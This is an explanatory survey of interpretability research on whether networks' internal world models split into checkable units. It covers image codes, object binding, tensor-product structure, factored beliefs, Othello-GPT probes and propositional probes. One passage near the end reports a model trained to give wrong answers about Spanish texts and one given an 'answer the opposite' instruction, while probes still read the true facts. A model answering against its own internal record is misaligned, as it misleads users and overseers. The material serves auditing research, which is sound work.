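The form of the state can affect whether a simple method works. *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control* (2026) compares successful and failed runs of several control models. In some designs but not others, a few dimensions of the activations linearly separate the features that matter for robustness.

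### Is a discrete code a claim?

IRIS looks like the best case for separate units because its designers built them in. *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), which introduced the system, describes its encoder as building "a language of image tokens". Zhang (2026) reports in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* that the version trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong turns each frame of 64 by 64 pixels into 16 codes on a four-by-four grid, with each code drawn from a list of 512. An engineer can replace one code and keep the other 15, so the codes are separate units.

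It is less clear that a single code can be true or false. Code 137 alone is like a word, which is neither. Code 137 in the top left corner is more like one of Pratt's map units, a symbol at a location, and might mean that this square of the screen looks a certain way. But a square contains 256 pixels, and the ball could be at any of them. 512 codes are probably too few to have a separate one for every position of the ball combined with every arrangement of bricks and paddle. So either a code gives the ball's position only roughly, or neighbouring codes specify it together, in which case the claim about the ball belongs to the group.

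Zhang found that a linear probe could recover the ball's position from IRIS fairly well. In Breakout the R² was 0.85 for the ball's horizontal position and 0.58 for its vertical position, and in Pong it was at least 0.95. The probe recovered the paddle and the score in Breakout almost perfectly, but a probe on the raw pixels did just as well, so the network didn't have to learn them.

The raw pixels gave a much worse result for the ball, even though it is plainly visible in them. The R² for its horizontal position was −1.31, which is worse than always guessing the average. Zhang saw something similar in DIAMOND, a world model that uses no discrete codes. Scores for the ball were as low as −1.45 in DIAMOND's early layers and rose to 0.81 at its narrowest point. So a poor score from a coordinate probe doesn't show that a layer lacks the ball's position, because the layer may still represent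 it the way a picture does.

Zhang also replaced the 16 codes one at a time to see how much the network's predictions changed. In Breakout, replacing the code that covers the score and some of the bricks had the largest effect, changing about half of the predicted codes. The size of the effect was only moderately correlated with a code's distance from the ball (about 0.56 in Breakout and 0.13 in Pong).

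This shows that some codes matter more than others, but not what any of them means. A better test would replace a code that contains the ball with one for an empty square, and check whether the ball disappears from the next frame while everything else stays the same. Zhang's other intervention has the same weakness. Pushing the activations further along the ball's direction changed the predictions more, but a larger push in almost any direction would probably do that. A better test would check whether the predicted ball moved to the right place.

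Some designers find it useful to keep a grid. EMERALD, the control model in *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025), has a spatial state that is meant to make its predictions more accurate. But a grid helps a person check the model only if the cells correspond to something the person can describe, and the objects in a scene usually spread over several cells.

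### An elephant and a pink ball

If objects are the parts, a representation of two objects might be a simple combination of the representations of each. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) tested this with generated images of an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. They put the images through ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, added its representations of the first two, and compared the sum with its representation of the third.

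Klindt and colleagues measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Suppose the elephant's vector is (3, 1) and the ball's is (1, 3). Their similarity is 0.6, and their sum is (4, 4). If the image of both gives (2, 2), its similarity to the sum is 1. The baseline was the similarity between the two separate objects. Over ten examples, the sum's similarity to the image of both was clearly higher than this baseline in the network (*p* < 0.00001) but not in the pixels (*p* ≈ 0.88). The method also worked on photographs of a dog and a cat.

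Adding fails in pixels because two photographs added together give a double exposure, with the background of each showing through the other. In the network, adding seems to work more like the word "and", so this representation resembles a list ("there is an elephant", "there is a pink ball") more than a picture. Each claim can be true or false, and subtracting the ball should leave roughly the elephant.

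This is limited evidence. Cosine similarity ignores length, so it can't distinguish a sum from an average, as the example with (2, 2) shows, and ten examples is a small sample. More importantly, the sum doesn't depend on where the ball is in the image of both. If the sum matched that image equally well with the ball on the left or the right, the representation would have lost the layout of the scene. Klindt and colleagues also found that "pink ball" minus "ball" plus "elephant" comes close to "pink elephant". But if "pink" is the same direction for every object, adding directions can't show which of two objects is pink. A network needs some way to keep each object's properties together, which psychologists call binding.

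### Patches or objects?

Li and colleagues looked for binding in the patches of vision transformers. They trained probes to take the activations of two patches and say whether both belong to the same object. A linear probe, which adds a score for each patch, is badly suited to this. Suppose patches of one car have the value 1 and patches of another have −1. Two patches of the first car add up to 2, two of the second to −2, and one of each to 0, so no single threshold separates "same" from "different". Multiplying works better, because the product is 1 for either car and −1 for a mixed pair. With whole activations *x* and *y*, the score becomes

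*x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*

where the matrix *W* and the number *b* are what the probe learns.

This probe was right for 90.2 per cent of pairs in DINOv2-Large, compared with 72.6 per cent for always answering "different". It scored 84.2 per cent on a vision transformer trained on labelled images, 82.9 per cent on CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and only 76.3 per cent on MAE, which learned to fill in missing parts of images. So dividing an image into patches isn't enough to produce binding, and the training also matters.

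To test whether the information has a role, Li and colleagues took the component of each activation that the probe relies on and shuffled it among the patches. A retrained classifier then separated individual objects less well, and its overlap score fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. When they instead gave every patch of an object the average component for that object, the score rose to 37.0 per cent. This is decent evidence that the component helps to separate objects, though Li and colleagues do not claim that binding causes better performance on other tasks.

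Binding also changes from layer to layer. In an image with two identical red cars, another red car and a red boat, the early layers of DINOv2-Large grouped patches by surface appearance and the middle layers by individual object. The later layers increasingly grouped the red cars together. A probe for each patch's position became much less accurate at layer 21 of 24. Li and colleagues suggest that the network drops position information once it no longer needs it to tell similar things apart.

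Even in layers where binding is strong, it has limits. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how the probe's confidence that two patches of the same object belong together depends on the distance *d* between them. A curve of this form fits well:

*P*(*d*) = *a*e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

Only the first term shrinks with distance. For DINOv3-Large on one set of images, λ was about 5.5, so the first term falls to 37 per cent of its size every five or six patches. The constant *c* was about 0.43. In large objects from another set, the probe gave pairs of neighbouring patches a probability of 0.74 and pairs more than 22 patches apart a probability of 0.50.

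This makes the patches of large objects hard to group together. The probe correctly grouped 97.5 per cent of patch pairs in objects of two to four patches, but only 61.6 per cent in objects of 64 or more. It also confused two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points more often than two objects of different classes. It grouped the handle of a mug with the mug as readily as it grouped two patches of the mug, so it didn't appear to distinguish the handle as a separate part.

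The decline with distance may come partly from the probe. Distant patches usually belong to different objects, so a probe could learn to predict "different" whenever two patches are far apart. Singal found the same decline with three types of probe, but he trained them all on ordinary images, where this pattern holds. He lists the statistics of objects in the training data as one of several possible causes, but did not run an intervention to distinguish between them.

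Early convolutional layers pass the part-for-part test, and so do the attention layers of Stable Diffusion, at least for depth and the outline of the main object. The middle layers of DINOv2 probably pass too, though what they encode about a patch includes which other patches belong with it. The last layers pass only in part. A simple classifier can still label their patches by kind, such as "car", but a patch may no longer contain information about which car it shows. A single vector for a whole scene has no grid of patches, so any parts it has must be of another kind.

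Objects seem to be better candidates for units than patches. A claim that there is a mug on the table can be wrong, Chen and colleagues could move one object while keeping much of the scene, and networks group patches into objects without being explicitly trained to. Patch boundaries are set by the designers' grid. But the network's own boundaries aren't sharp, since they depend on an object's size, its neighbours and the layer. To check whether a network had registered two identical vans in a car park, it would be better to look in the middle layers, because the last layer might encode only "van".

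## Do networks build their models from reusable parts?

Adding up directions can't show who chases whom, just as it can't show which of two objects is pink. Suppose a language network represents "cats" as (2, 1), "chase" as (0, 3) and "dogs" as (1, −1), and adds these vectors to represent a sentence. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" then both come to (3, 3), though they describe different events. In language, the binding problem is to keep track of which word goes where, as well as which words are present.

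A network could avoid the problem by giving "cats as subject" and "cats as object" two unrelated directions. But with 1,000 nouns and ten positions it would need 10,000 directions, and nothing it had learned about cats as subjects would help with cats as objects. A sentence-like representation instead reuses one part for "cats" and another for "subject", and combines them by a rule. If networks do the same, that is the strongest reason to think their models resemble lists of sentences.

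### Fillers and roles

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed such a rule for vectors, the tensor product representation. The elements of a structure are called fillers, and their positions are called roles. Each filler and each role has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, you multiply every number in one vector by every number in the other. Binding (2, 1) to (1, 3), for example, gives the four numbers 2, 6, 1 and 3. To represent the whole structure, you do this for every filler-role pair and add the resulting lists together, position by position.

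McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, use a version that also stretches, turns and shifts the result:

*E* = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

Here *f*₁ is the first filler, *r*₁ is its role, ⊗ is the tensor product, *W* is a matrix and *b* is a fixed vector.

Suppose the fillers A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the letter pair CA, C in first place gives 3 × (1, 0) = (3, 0), and A in second place gives 1 × (0, 1) = (0, 1). Their sum, (3, 1), encodes the pair. The pair AC gives (1, 3) instead, so the encoding depends on the order of the letters.

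In this simple case you can read the letters directly from the numbers. Now let *W* turn each (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*, *x* − *y*), and let *b* be (1, 0). CA becomes (5, 2) and AC becomes (5, −2). Neither number stands for a letter, because each letter affects both numbers. A later layer could still recover the letters from (5, 2) by subtracting *b* to get (4, 2), then taking half the sum, 3, for C and half the difference, 1, for A. An activation can therefore have real constituents that you can't find by looking at its numbers one at a time.

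### Replacing a network's encodings with a formula

McCoy and colleagues don't claim that networks compute tensor products. Their claim is that the activations of ordinary networks end up with this structure anyway. To test it, they use a method called DISCOVER, which has three steps:

1. Record a trained network's activations for many inputs, and guess which fillers and roles it uses.
2. Adjust the filler vectors, the role vectors, *W* and *b* until the formula's results are as close as possible to the recorded activations.
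3. Give the formula's result to the rest of the network in place of the network's own activation, and check whether the output is still entirely correct.

They first trained four kinds of small network to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. (Interleaving turns QMZVR into QRMVZ.) The guess about roles mattered a great deal. In the list QMZC, the role of M could be second from the left, third from the right, both together, or "between Q and Z". All the letters could also share one role, which amounts to plain addition.

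When each role combined the position from the left with the position from the right, the formula worked for every kind of network and every task. Its average accuracy was above 99 per cent in eleven of the twelve combinations of network and task, and 97.3 per cent in the other. A single shared role failed except in networks that had learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task for which the original order is irrelevant. There it worked well, so these networks apparently encode order only when they need it. The number of adjustable parts doesn't explain the success of the combined-position roles, since there were only 21 of them, and the 729 roles based on neighbouring letters did worse.

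McCoy and colleagues then studied seven open language models, from GPT-2-XL (2019) to Gemma-3-27b (2025). They suspected that the activation at a full stop summarises the sentence before it, so they trained a separate network to reconstruct the sentence from that activation. For sentences like "The spy helped the poet", this network made no mistakes, even when it received the formula's version of the activation, with the roles subject, verb and object. For longer sentences with varied grammar, roles based on word order worked much better than roles based on grammar. These models seem to store mainly word order at the full stop.

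Oddly, the separate network reconstructed more of the longer sentences from the formula's imitations than from the real activations. It reconstructed 71 per cent from the middle-layer activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and 96 per cent from the imitations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model has this structure in a noisy form and that the formula removes the noise. On their view, networks approximate symbol systems without exactly implementing them. Their conclusion is plausible, because the separate network had learned only from the noisy originals. But the formula also receives the words and their positions directly, so it may supply information that the model had partly lost. As McCoy and colleagues acknowledge, a formula that fits well can contain more than the network does.

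To test whether a language model relies on the structure, the researchers replaced GPT-OSS's activations with ones computed from the formula, for the whole input and at every layer. The six test tasks were arithmetic, syllogisms, short Python programs and three ways of rewriting a sentence. With roles designed for each task, the model stayed within 2.4 percentage points of its normal accuracy. The formula worked best when each word's activation also included the words before it, so a single activation seems to hold many pairs.

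### Moving an adjective

If the formula is right, a researcher should be able to change one pair and leave the rest alone. Take the sentence "The economists stopped the polite tourists." To move "polite" to the economists, McCoy and colleagues subtract one bound pair from the activations and add another:

new activation = old activation − *W*(*f*(polite) ⊗ *r*(object adjective)) + *W*(*f*(polite) ⊗ *r*(subject adjective))

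When asked to put the sentence into the present tense, GPT-OSS answered as if it had read about polite economists. Edits of this kind worked 98 per cent of the time. Moving a whole relative clause worked 96 per cent of the time, even though one of the verbs then sometimes had to change from singular to plural. Across 31 kinds of edit on the six tasks, the average success rate was 90 per cent.

In GPT-OSS, the researchers could usually replace a word with another by editing only that word's activations. Moving a word to a new position worked much less well unless they also edited the activations of other words. So the model represents a word's identity fairly locally, but its representation of the word's place in the structure is spread over the sentence.

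These edits could succeed even if the formula had stored a separate vector for each pairing. McCoy and colleagues therefore fitted it again without certain pairings, such as C in third place, and tested it on inputs that contained them. Suppose a list has three of these unfamiliar pairings. If the network's codes for different pairings were unrelated, the formula could at best put the three remaining letters in a random order, which would be right one time in six. It did far better than chance for nearly all the networks, except small transformers trained to interleave letters and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. This success is good evidence of reusable parts, because the formula could derive "C in third place" from C in other places and other letters in third place.

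However, the networks had already been trained on the pairings that were new to the formula, and networks often do badly with combinations that weren't in their training data. In 2020, for example, Kim and Linzen found that networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop an orderly code only for the combinations in its training data.

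### From sentences to scenes

A filler bound to a role is a small checkable claim about a text. For instance, "polite" bound to "subject adjective" is wrong if the adjective belonged to the object. Neither part is true or false on its own. The separate filler and role vectors are less suitable as units, partly because they aren't unique. Doubling every filler and halving every role would leave the formula's results unchanged.

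A claim about the world usually needs more than one pair. "Spy as subject" describes an event only when combined with "helped" and "poet", and researchers have built propositional probes to look for such combinations. The network may not represent even a complete combination as true, since the sentence could begin with "if".

Grammatical roles can also differ from roles in an event. In "The poet was helped by the spy", the poet is the subject but the spy does the helping. A useful test would check whether one role vector for the helper works in both the active and passive versions of this sentence. If it does, the network has a reusable part for the event as well as for the grammar.

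These results are harder to extend to places and scenes. All the tasks used inputs that were already strings of symbols, and McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that a simple program could do each task perfectly. DISCOVER also needs a person to supply the fillers and roles. That would be easy for a chessboard, with pieces as fillers and squares as roles, but a photograph of a coastline isn't already divided into fillers and roles.

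Even success on a chessboard would not rule out a map, because neighbouring squares could have similar role vectors. The roles would then be laid out like Greenberg's seating chart. Fillers and roles can vary continuously, but McCoy and colleagues tested only discrete ones.

### Can a transformer build a tree?

Klein is more sceptical about structure in transformers. He sorts formats by how much order they impose on their items. A set imposes none, a list puts its items in a single line, and a tree allows more complicated relations, such as a phrase inside a phrase. Human grammar seems to require something like a tree. Klein asks which properties of transformers' processing stay the same when the input changes, to see which formats they can support.

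In some transformers every token can draw on every other. If *X* is the list of input vectors, *P* is a way of shuffling it and *T* is the transformer, then

*T*(*PX*) = *P* *T*(*X*)

so shuffling the input just shuffles the output in the same way. As with the patches of an image, only an added position code lets such a network tell "cats eat fish" from "fish eat cats".

Most models that write text let a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. This puts the tokens in order, but it also stops later words from affecting the activations of earlier ones. Klein compares "To fish, you need a rod" with "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first and a noun in the second. The words up to that point are the same, so its activation has to be the same in both, and the network can't go back and attach "fish" to a different branch of a tree.

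Klein admits that this isn't a knockdown argument, since a later token could carry a tree of everything so far. He sees no obvious way for transformers to do this, because every position would need to support arbitrarily complex structures. (His paper is a draft that he archived in 2025, saying he was not entirely happy with it, and its examples come from the first GPT model.)

The later experiments suggest that GPT-OSS does something like this, at least for short sentences. Its activations contain earlier words together with their grammatical roles. Edits that followed a sentence's structure worked well, while edits that followed only word order mostly failed. The activations at full stops in the seven language models fit Klein's view better, since they seem to contain more information about word order than grammar. Perhaps the results differ because GPT-OSS was given a grammatical task.

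Klein could also reply that a list of words with grammatical labels is still a list. In a tree, you can move a phrase by moving one branch, but McCoy and colleagues had to edit many pairs to move a prepositional phrase. The network itself may still have a single operation for moving phrases, because they studied what the activations contain, not how the network computes with them. Klein's question about processing therefore remains open.

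### Would the world's own variables reappear?

Text comes divided into words, but nobody labels the things it describes, so why would a network divide those things the way the world does? *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) gives a mathematical answer for an idealised case.

Suppose hidden variables *z*, such as temperature and wind, generate the data *x* = ψ(*z*). A network with representation Φ has learned the world model if Φ(*x*) = *T*(*z*), where *T* is a simple transformation, such as a linear one. Li and colleagues use a similar definition, but they let a person choose the variables, which don't have to be the ones that generated the data.

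Data alone can't identify these variables. Suppose temperature and wind are independent and follow the same bell curve. Then their sum and difference, suitably scaled, are also independent and follow that bell curve. The sum and difference could therefore explain any data that temperature and wind could, and just as well. A theorem extends this problem to continuous variables with any distribution. Choosing axes for the toy weather network presents the same problem.

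Zhang and colleagues get around this by assuming that networks tend to learn simple functions. They treat every variable as a string of bits with the values −1 and 1, because computers store all numbers as bits. Any function of bits equals a weighted sum of products of those bits, and its degree is the number of bits in the longest product. For example, 2*x*₁ + *x*₃ has degree 1 and *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ has degree 3. They assume that a network learns the solution whose steps have the lowest total degree.

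For a single task, working out the hidden variables first never lowers the total. With many tasks it can, because the tasks share the cost. If *s*ᵢ is the number of degrees that the shared representation saves on task *i*, and there are *d* hidden bits, then

total saving ≥ *s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ − *d*²

where *d*² is the most that the representation itself can cost. With three hidden bits the cost is at most 9, so five tasks that each save two degrees make the representation worthwhile.

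This explains why a network would learn some shared representation. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under further assumptions, the representation recovers the true variables, though the result is sensitive to the network's architecture. Both the network and the tasks have to favour low degree. So the variables recovered under the theorem are probably whichever ones make the tasks simple, and a network trained on different tasks might recover different variables.

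Two other assumptions matter for world models. The data must determine the hidden variables completely, which ordinary text rarely does. For example, "The ball rolled behind the wall" leaves open where the ball stopped. Zhang and colleagues also generally assume that every combination of values can occur. The four towns on the map can be in any combination of positions, but not every combination of the six distances between them is possible.

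### Beliefs about several things at once

When the data leave the hidden state uncertain, the best a predictor can do is give each possible state a probability. In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues found that small transformers learn to do this when trained on sequences from a simple process with hidden states. With three states, each set of probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle, because the probabilities add up to 1. A linear function of the network's activations recovers that point.

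Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, studied what happens when several processes run at the same time. If the chance of heat is 0.8, the chance of wind is 0.3, and the two are independent, then the chance of both is 0.24, so there is no need to store that third number. Shai and colleagues used five processes, each of which takes two numbers to track. Tracking them separately therefore takes ten numbers, while a joint table of all the combinations takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

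Researchers merged the outputs of five processes into single tokens, so nothing in the data marked the five parts. A four-layer transformer still learned to separate them. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its activations, whereas a joint table covering every combination of the processes' states would have needed 135. The network's beliefs about the five processes lay in directions almost at right angles. Larger networks, which had plenty of room for the joint table, gave similar results.

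Shai and colleagues then replaced some of the tokens at random. A random token carries no information about any of the processes, and because nothing marks which tokens are random, the correct beliefs about the five processes depend on one another. Ten numbers no longer capture those beliefs exactly. Early in training, the networks still used about ten dimensions and lost some accuracy as a result. With more noise, they later expanded to more dimensions, but with a little noise they stayed close to the simpler form. For auditors, this means that a tidy division inside a network may come from how networks learn and may leave out real connections between the things represented.

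In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) extended the work to agents that respond to each other. They proved that separate beliefs are still enough if the observer sees what both agents do and starts with independent beliefs about them. They then replaced a trained transformer's belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. The network's predictions moved about 98 per cent of the way to what the new combination implied, though the method didn't work for every process.

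In another experiment, hiding one agent's actions made separate tracking harder. The correct beliefs took up 8 dimensions when both agents' actions were visible and about 22 when one agent's were hidden. The number of dimensions the networks used rose from 16 to 27 on average. Most text leaves out much of what the people in it do, so a language model may often be in the harder situation.

The separate beliefs in these experiments are close to being separately checkable. Each can be more or less accurate, and researchers can change one without changing the others. Within a belief about three states, though, raising one probability means lowering at least one other, so the smallest unit is the whole belief, which is a single point in the triangle.

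It is less certain that the division is privileged over other possible ones. Ehrlich and colleagues prove that any process with two streams of output can be treated as two agents responding to each other, even if there aren't really two agents. They also point out that the same process may divide in several ways, and that nobody knows which one a transformer tends to use. All this work used small networks and artificial data for which the researchers already knew the answer.

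### Natural abstractions

Some researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, expect something similar in large networks. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, efficient ways of summarising the world depend largely on the world itself, so different learners tend to arrive at the same ones. A capable network would then have concepts of trees and dogs for much the same reasons that people do. If people could find such concepts in the network's world model, they could use them to specify an AI system's goals.

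Supporters add that a world model probably has a consistent format, because many other parts of the system have to use it. Someone who worked out the format could decode the whole model at once instead of one feature at a time. DISCOVER offers some small-scale support for this, since vectors fitted to some pairings predicted others.

Critics object that the same situation can be divided in many ways. A model of a town's population might group people by job or by ethnicity, and it might contain several overlapping versions of a concept, each a rough match for the human one. Training can affect which versions a network emphasises and which it leaves out. Othello-GPT, for example, represents pieces as "current player's" and "opponent's" rather than black and white, which suits a network that has to predict moves for each player in turn. Even a strong form of the hypothesis would not mean that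 people could understand every concept in a network. The hypothesis is more convincing for concepts like dogs and trees than for those an advanced system might use in an unfamiliar field.

Supporters want a world model to divide into parts, but they also argue that a good one has to connect everything. For example, a chess player who is losing an argument may also play worse chess, and a model that kept the argument and the game apart would miss this. The more such connections a model includes, the less its parts can vary independently. Shai and colleagues' networks were easiest to divide when the processes were unrelated.

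## Can single facts be read from a network and checked one at a time?

A board game is a good place to look for separate facts, because its rules divide the board into named squares. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc may change colour several times in a game, so knowing who placed it doesn't tell you what colour it is now.

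Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer transformer, on 20 million games of random legal moves in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). The network received only lists of moves and learned to predict the next one. Its top prediction was illegal 93 per cent of the time before training and 0.01 per cent after. It can't have done this by memorising games, because a copy trained without any games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games, still had an error rate of only 0.02 per cent.

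### One probe for each square

Li and colleagues trained 64 probes, one for each square, to classify the square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 per cent of the time, only a little better than the 27 to 29 per cent error on an untrained network. The error fell to 1.7 per cent when the probes were small neural networks.

That success might still be due to the probe. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a powerful probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board state from those moves.

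Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the network uses the information the probes detected. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the changed board. If that board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 cases, they counted an average of 0.12 errors per case, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone.

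In another 1,000 cases, the changed board could never occur in a real game, but the network still made only 0.06 errors on average. This is good evidence that the squares can vary independently, because we would not expect a network that had only learned whole boards to handle an impossible one.

But the change didn't always last. In one example, the researchers changed the colour of a disc at the fifth layer and the next layer changed it back, presumably because the list of moves still implied the old colour. When they repeated the change at later layers, the network stopped changing it back. So the network can represent one square differently from what the moves imply, but changing it at a single layer may not be enough.

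### Why "mine" is easier to read than "black"

The linear probes failed because they were trained to predict the colour of the disc on each square. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, reached 99.6 per cent accuracy by training linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

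We can write +1 for a disc that belongs to the current player and −1 for one that belongs to the opponent, and +1 for black's turn and −1 for white's. The product of the two numbers is +1 for every black disc and −1 for every white one. A linear probe can only add, so it can't compute "black" from "mine" and whose turn it is, but a small neural network can. The original probes could therefore read "e4 is black" from a network that seems to have stored "e4 is mine".

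With the better description, Nanda and colleagues could change a square by adding a single vector at each layer. This left 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Erasing a disc left 0.02 errors. They also found directions for whether a disc had just changed colour, and editing these reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

Othello suits this kind of probing unusually well. The rules define the squares in advance, each square has only three possible states, and each token in the training data names a square. Whether a move is legal depends on the states of particular squares, so training rewards the network for tracking those states correctly. A photograph of a coastline or a paragraph about someone's childhood has none of these advantages.

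### Later tests on Othello

Later studies have supported the basic result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe can recover the board even from a one-layer Othello network. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven kinds of language model, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, and claims more direct evidence that these models learn the board.

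Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks how much of a probe's success the input alone could explain. He gave classifiers a record of which player had placed each disc but left out the changes of colour. When squares were labelled by black and white, the classifiers got 80 per cent right, more than the linear probe's 74 per cent. When the labels were "mine" and "theirs", the classifiers got 81 per cent right and the linear probe got 99 per cent. So the network does seem to work out the changes of colour, though only the probe for "mine" and "theirs" showed this.

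The same check weakens some other results. Simple counts of letter sequences in place names predict locations in New York City with an R² of 0.33, close to the 0.36 from Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on Llama-2-70b. For the whole world, the counts reach 0.61, well below the probe's 0.91. An auditor who finds that a probe works should therefore check how much a person could have guessed from the text alone.

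A high average accuracy can also hide squares that are read less accurately. Suppose two boards differ by one disc in the middle of a cluster, and both allow the same next moves. Confusing them doesn't hurt the network's next prediction, although the disc may matter later. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) argues that, other things being equal, networks represent such squares worse because training doesn't directly reward getting them right. It uses this to explain why Vafa and colleagues found Othello networks unreliable on boards that share the same legal moves. The 64 readings are therefore not equally reliable, and the least reliable may be those for squares that only matter several moves later.

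It is also unclear how much the network relies on the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often got all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it got all 64 squares right. This differs from the order in the usual account, summarised in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), in which the network first updates the board and then uses it to predict the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Changing a square late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors, so the network probably uses the board alongside these simpler rules.

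Othello-GPT also represents the whole board in the activation for the latest move, which makes it easy to find. Language models may not do this with the situations they read about. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B on texts about objects moving in and out of boxes, and probes could not recover the contents of all the boxes from the activation at the final token. To find out what such a model represents, a researcher may have to combine information from several tokens.

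### Joining Greg to Italy

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, developed a way to do this. They used Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions, and gave it texts about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. If a text contains "Greg lives in Italy. Laura lives in Peru", their method works like this:

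1. A name probe examines the activation at each token, halfway through the network, and finds "Greg" and "Laura". It has one direction for each name it knows. It picks the name whose direction has the highest dot product with the activation, or no name if all the dot products are too low.
2. A country probe finds "Italy" and "Peru" in the same way. Two more probes look for jobs and foods.
3. A formula measures how strongly each country is bound to each name.
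4. A small program joins each country to the name with the strongest binding, and outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy) and LivesIn(Laura, Peru).

The hard part was binding, or working out which name goes with which country. Feng and colleagues treat an activation as the sum of a vector for the word and a binding vector, which works like a tag. In a toy version with one number per tag, Greg might have 2 and Italy 3, while Laura has −2 and Peru −3. Multiplying the tags gives 6 for Greg and Italy but −6 for Greg and Peru, so Greg goes with Italy.

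To find these tags in a real network, the researchers first erased the difference between the two people's tags. The model then did no better than chance at matching people to countries, giving the right country a probability of about 0.5. Next, the researchers looked for one direction in the name's activation and another in the country's that raised this probability when they pushed both activations together. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the binding, and they form the binding subspace. Swapping only this part of two names' activations made the model answer as if the two people had swapped countries.

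The researchers trained the probes on simple sentences made from templates, then tested them on short stories and on Spanish translations. They compared the results with the model's answers to questions such as "What is the occupation of John?" In the table, overlap is the number of facts in both the output and the true list, divided by the number in either. If a probe outputs five of the six true facts and one false one, the overlap is 5 ÷ 7, or about 0.71.

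| Text | All six facts right: probes | All six facts right: model's answers | Overlap: probes | Overlap: model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97% | 100% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Short stories | 55% | 93% | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 26% | 40% | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The overlap on templates fell to 0.33 when a random 50-dimensional subspace replaced the binding subspace, which shows that the probes detected more than individual words. But asking the model usually works at least as well as using the probes, provided the model answers honestly.

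### When the probes and the model disagree

The probes are more useful when the model's answers are wrong. Feng and colleagues tested three such cases:

- **A misleading instruction.** They put "Always answer the opposite" before the text. The overlap for the model's answers fell to about 0.5, but the probes still scored 0.99 on templates, 0.90 on stories and 0.76 on Spanish.
- **A hidden fault.** They trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. Its overlap fell to zero, while the probes scored 0.68, though they got all six facts right only 9 per cent of the time.
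- **Gender bias.** Some texts gave people jobs that went against stereotypes, such as a female chief executive. The model's answers often followed the stereotype anyway. The probes did so less often, but they were also biased.

The first two cases suggest that a network can keep a fairly accurate record of a text and still answer wrongly. The third shows that the record itself can be wrong. If the network has bound "chief executive" to "male", someone who reads the binding will notice the mistake only if they also read the text.

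These are probably the best results so far for reading separate facts from a language network, but the probes don't read the whole fact. In these texts, a country is always where somebody lives and a food is always what somebody likes, so the program can add "LivesIn" without finding anything in the network that means "lives in". A text that said Greg had left Italy for good might well produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy). Chalmers has a similar worry, that finding *kill* and *humans* active doesn't show whether the system represents killing humans or not killing them.

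The method also had trouble with three people, because the measure of binding didn't clearly separate the second from the third. And the facts may not be fully independent. If Greg has one tag that connects him to his country, his job and his food, changing that tag would probably change all three facts. A researcher would have to edit the country's tag instead to change only his country.

### Is there a direction for truth?

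Propositional probes can identify the claims in a text, but not whether the network treats them as true. Truth probes are meant to detect that for any sentence. To build one, researchers record the network's activations for sentences they know to be true or false, and look for a difference between the two groups. If the same difference held for every subject, an auditor could use one probe instead of thousands.

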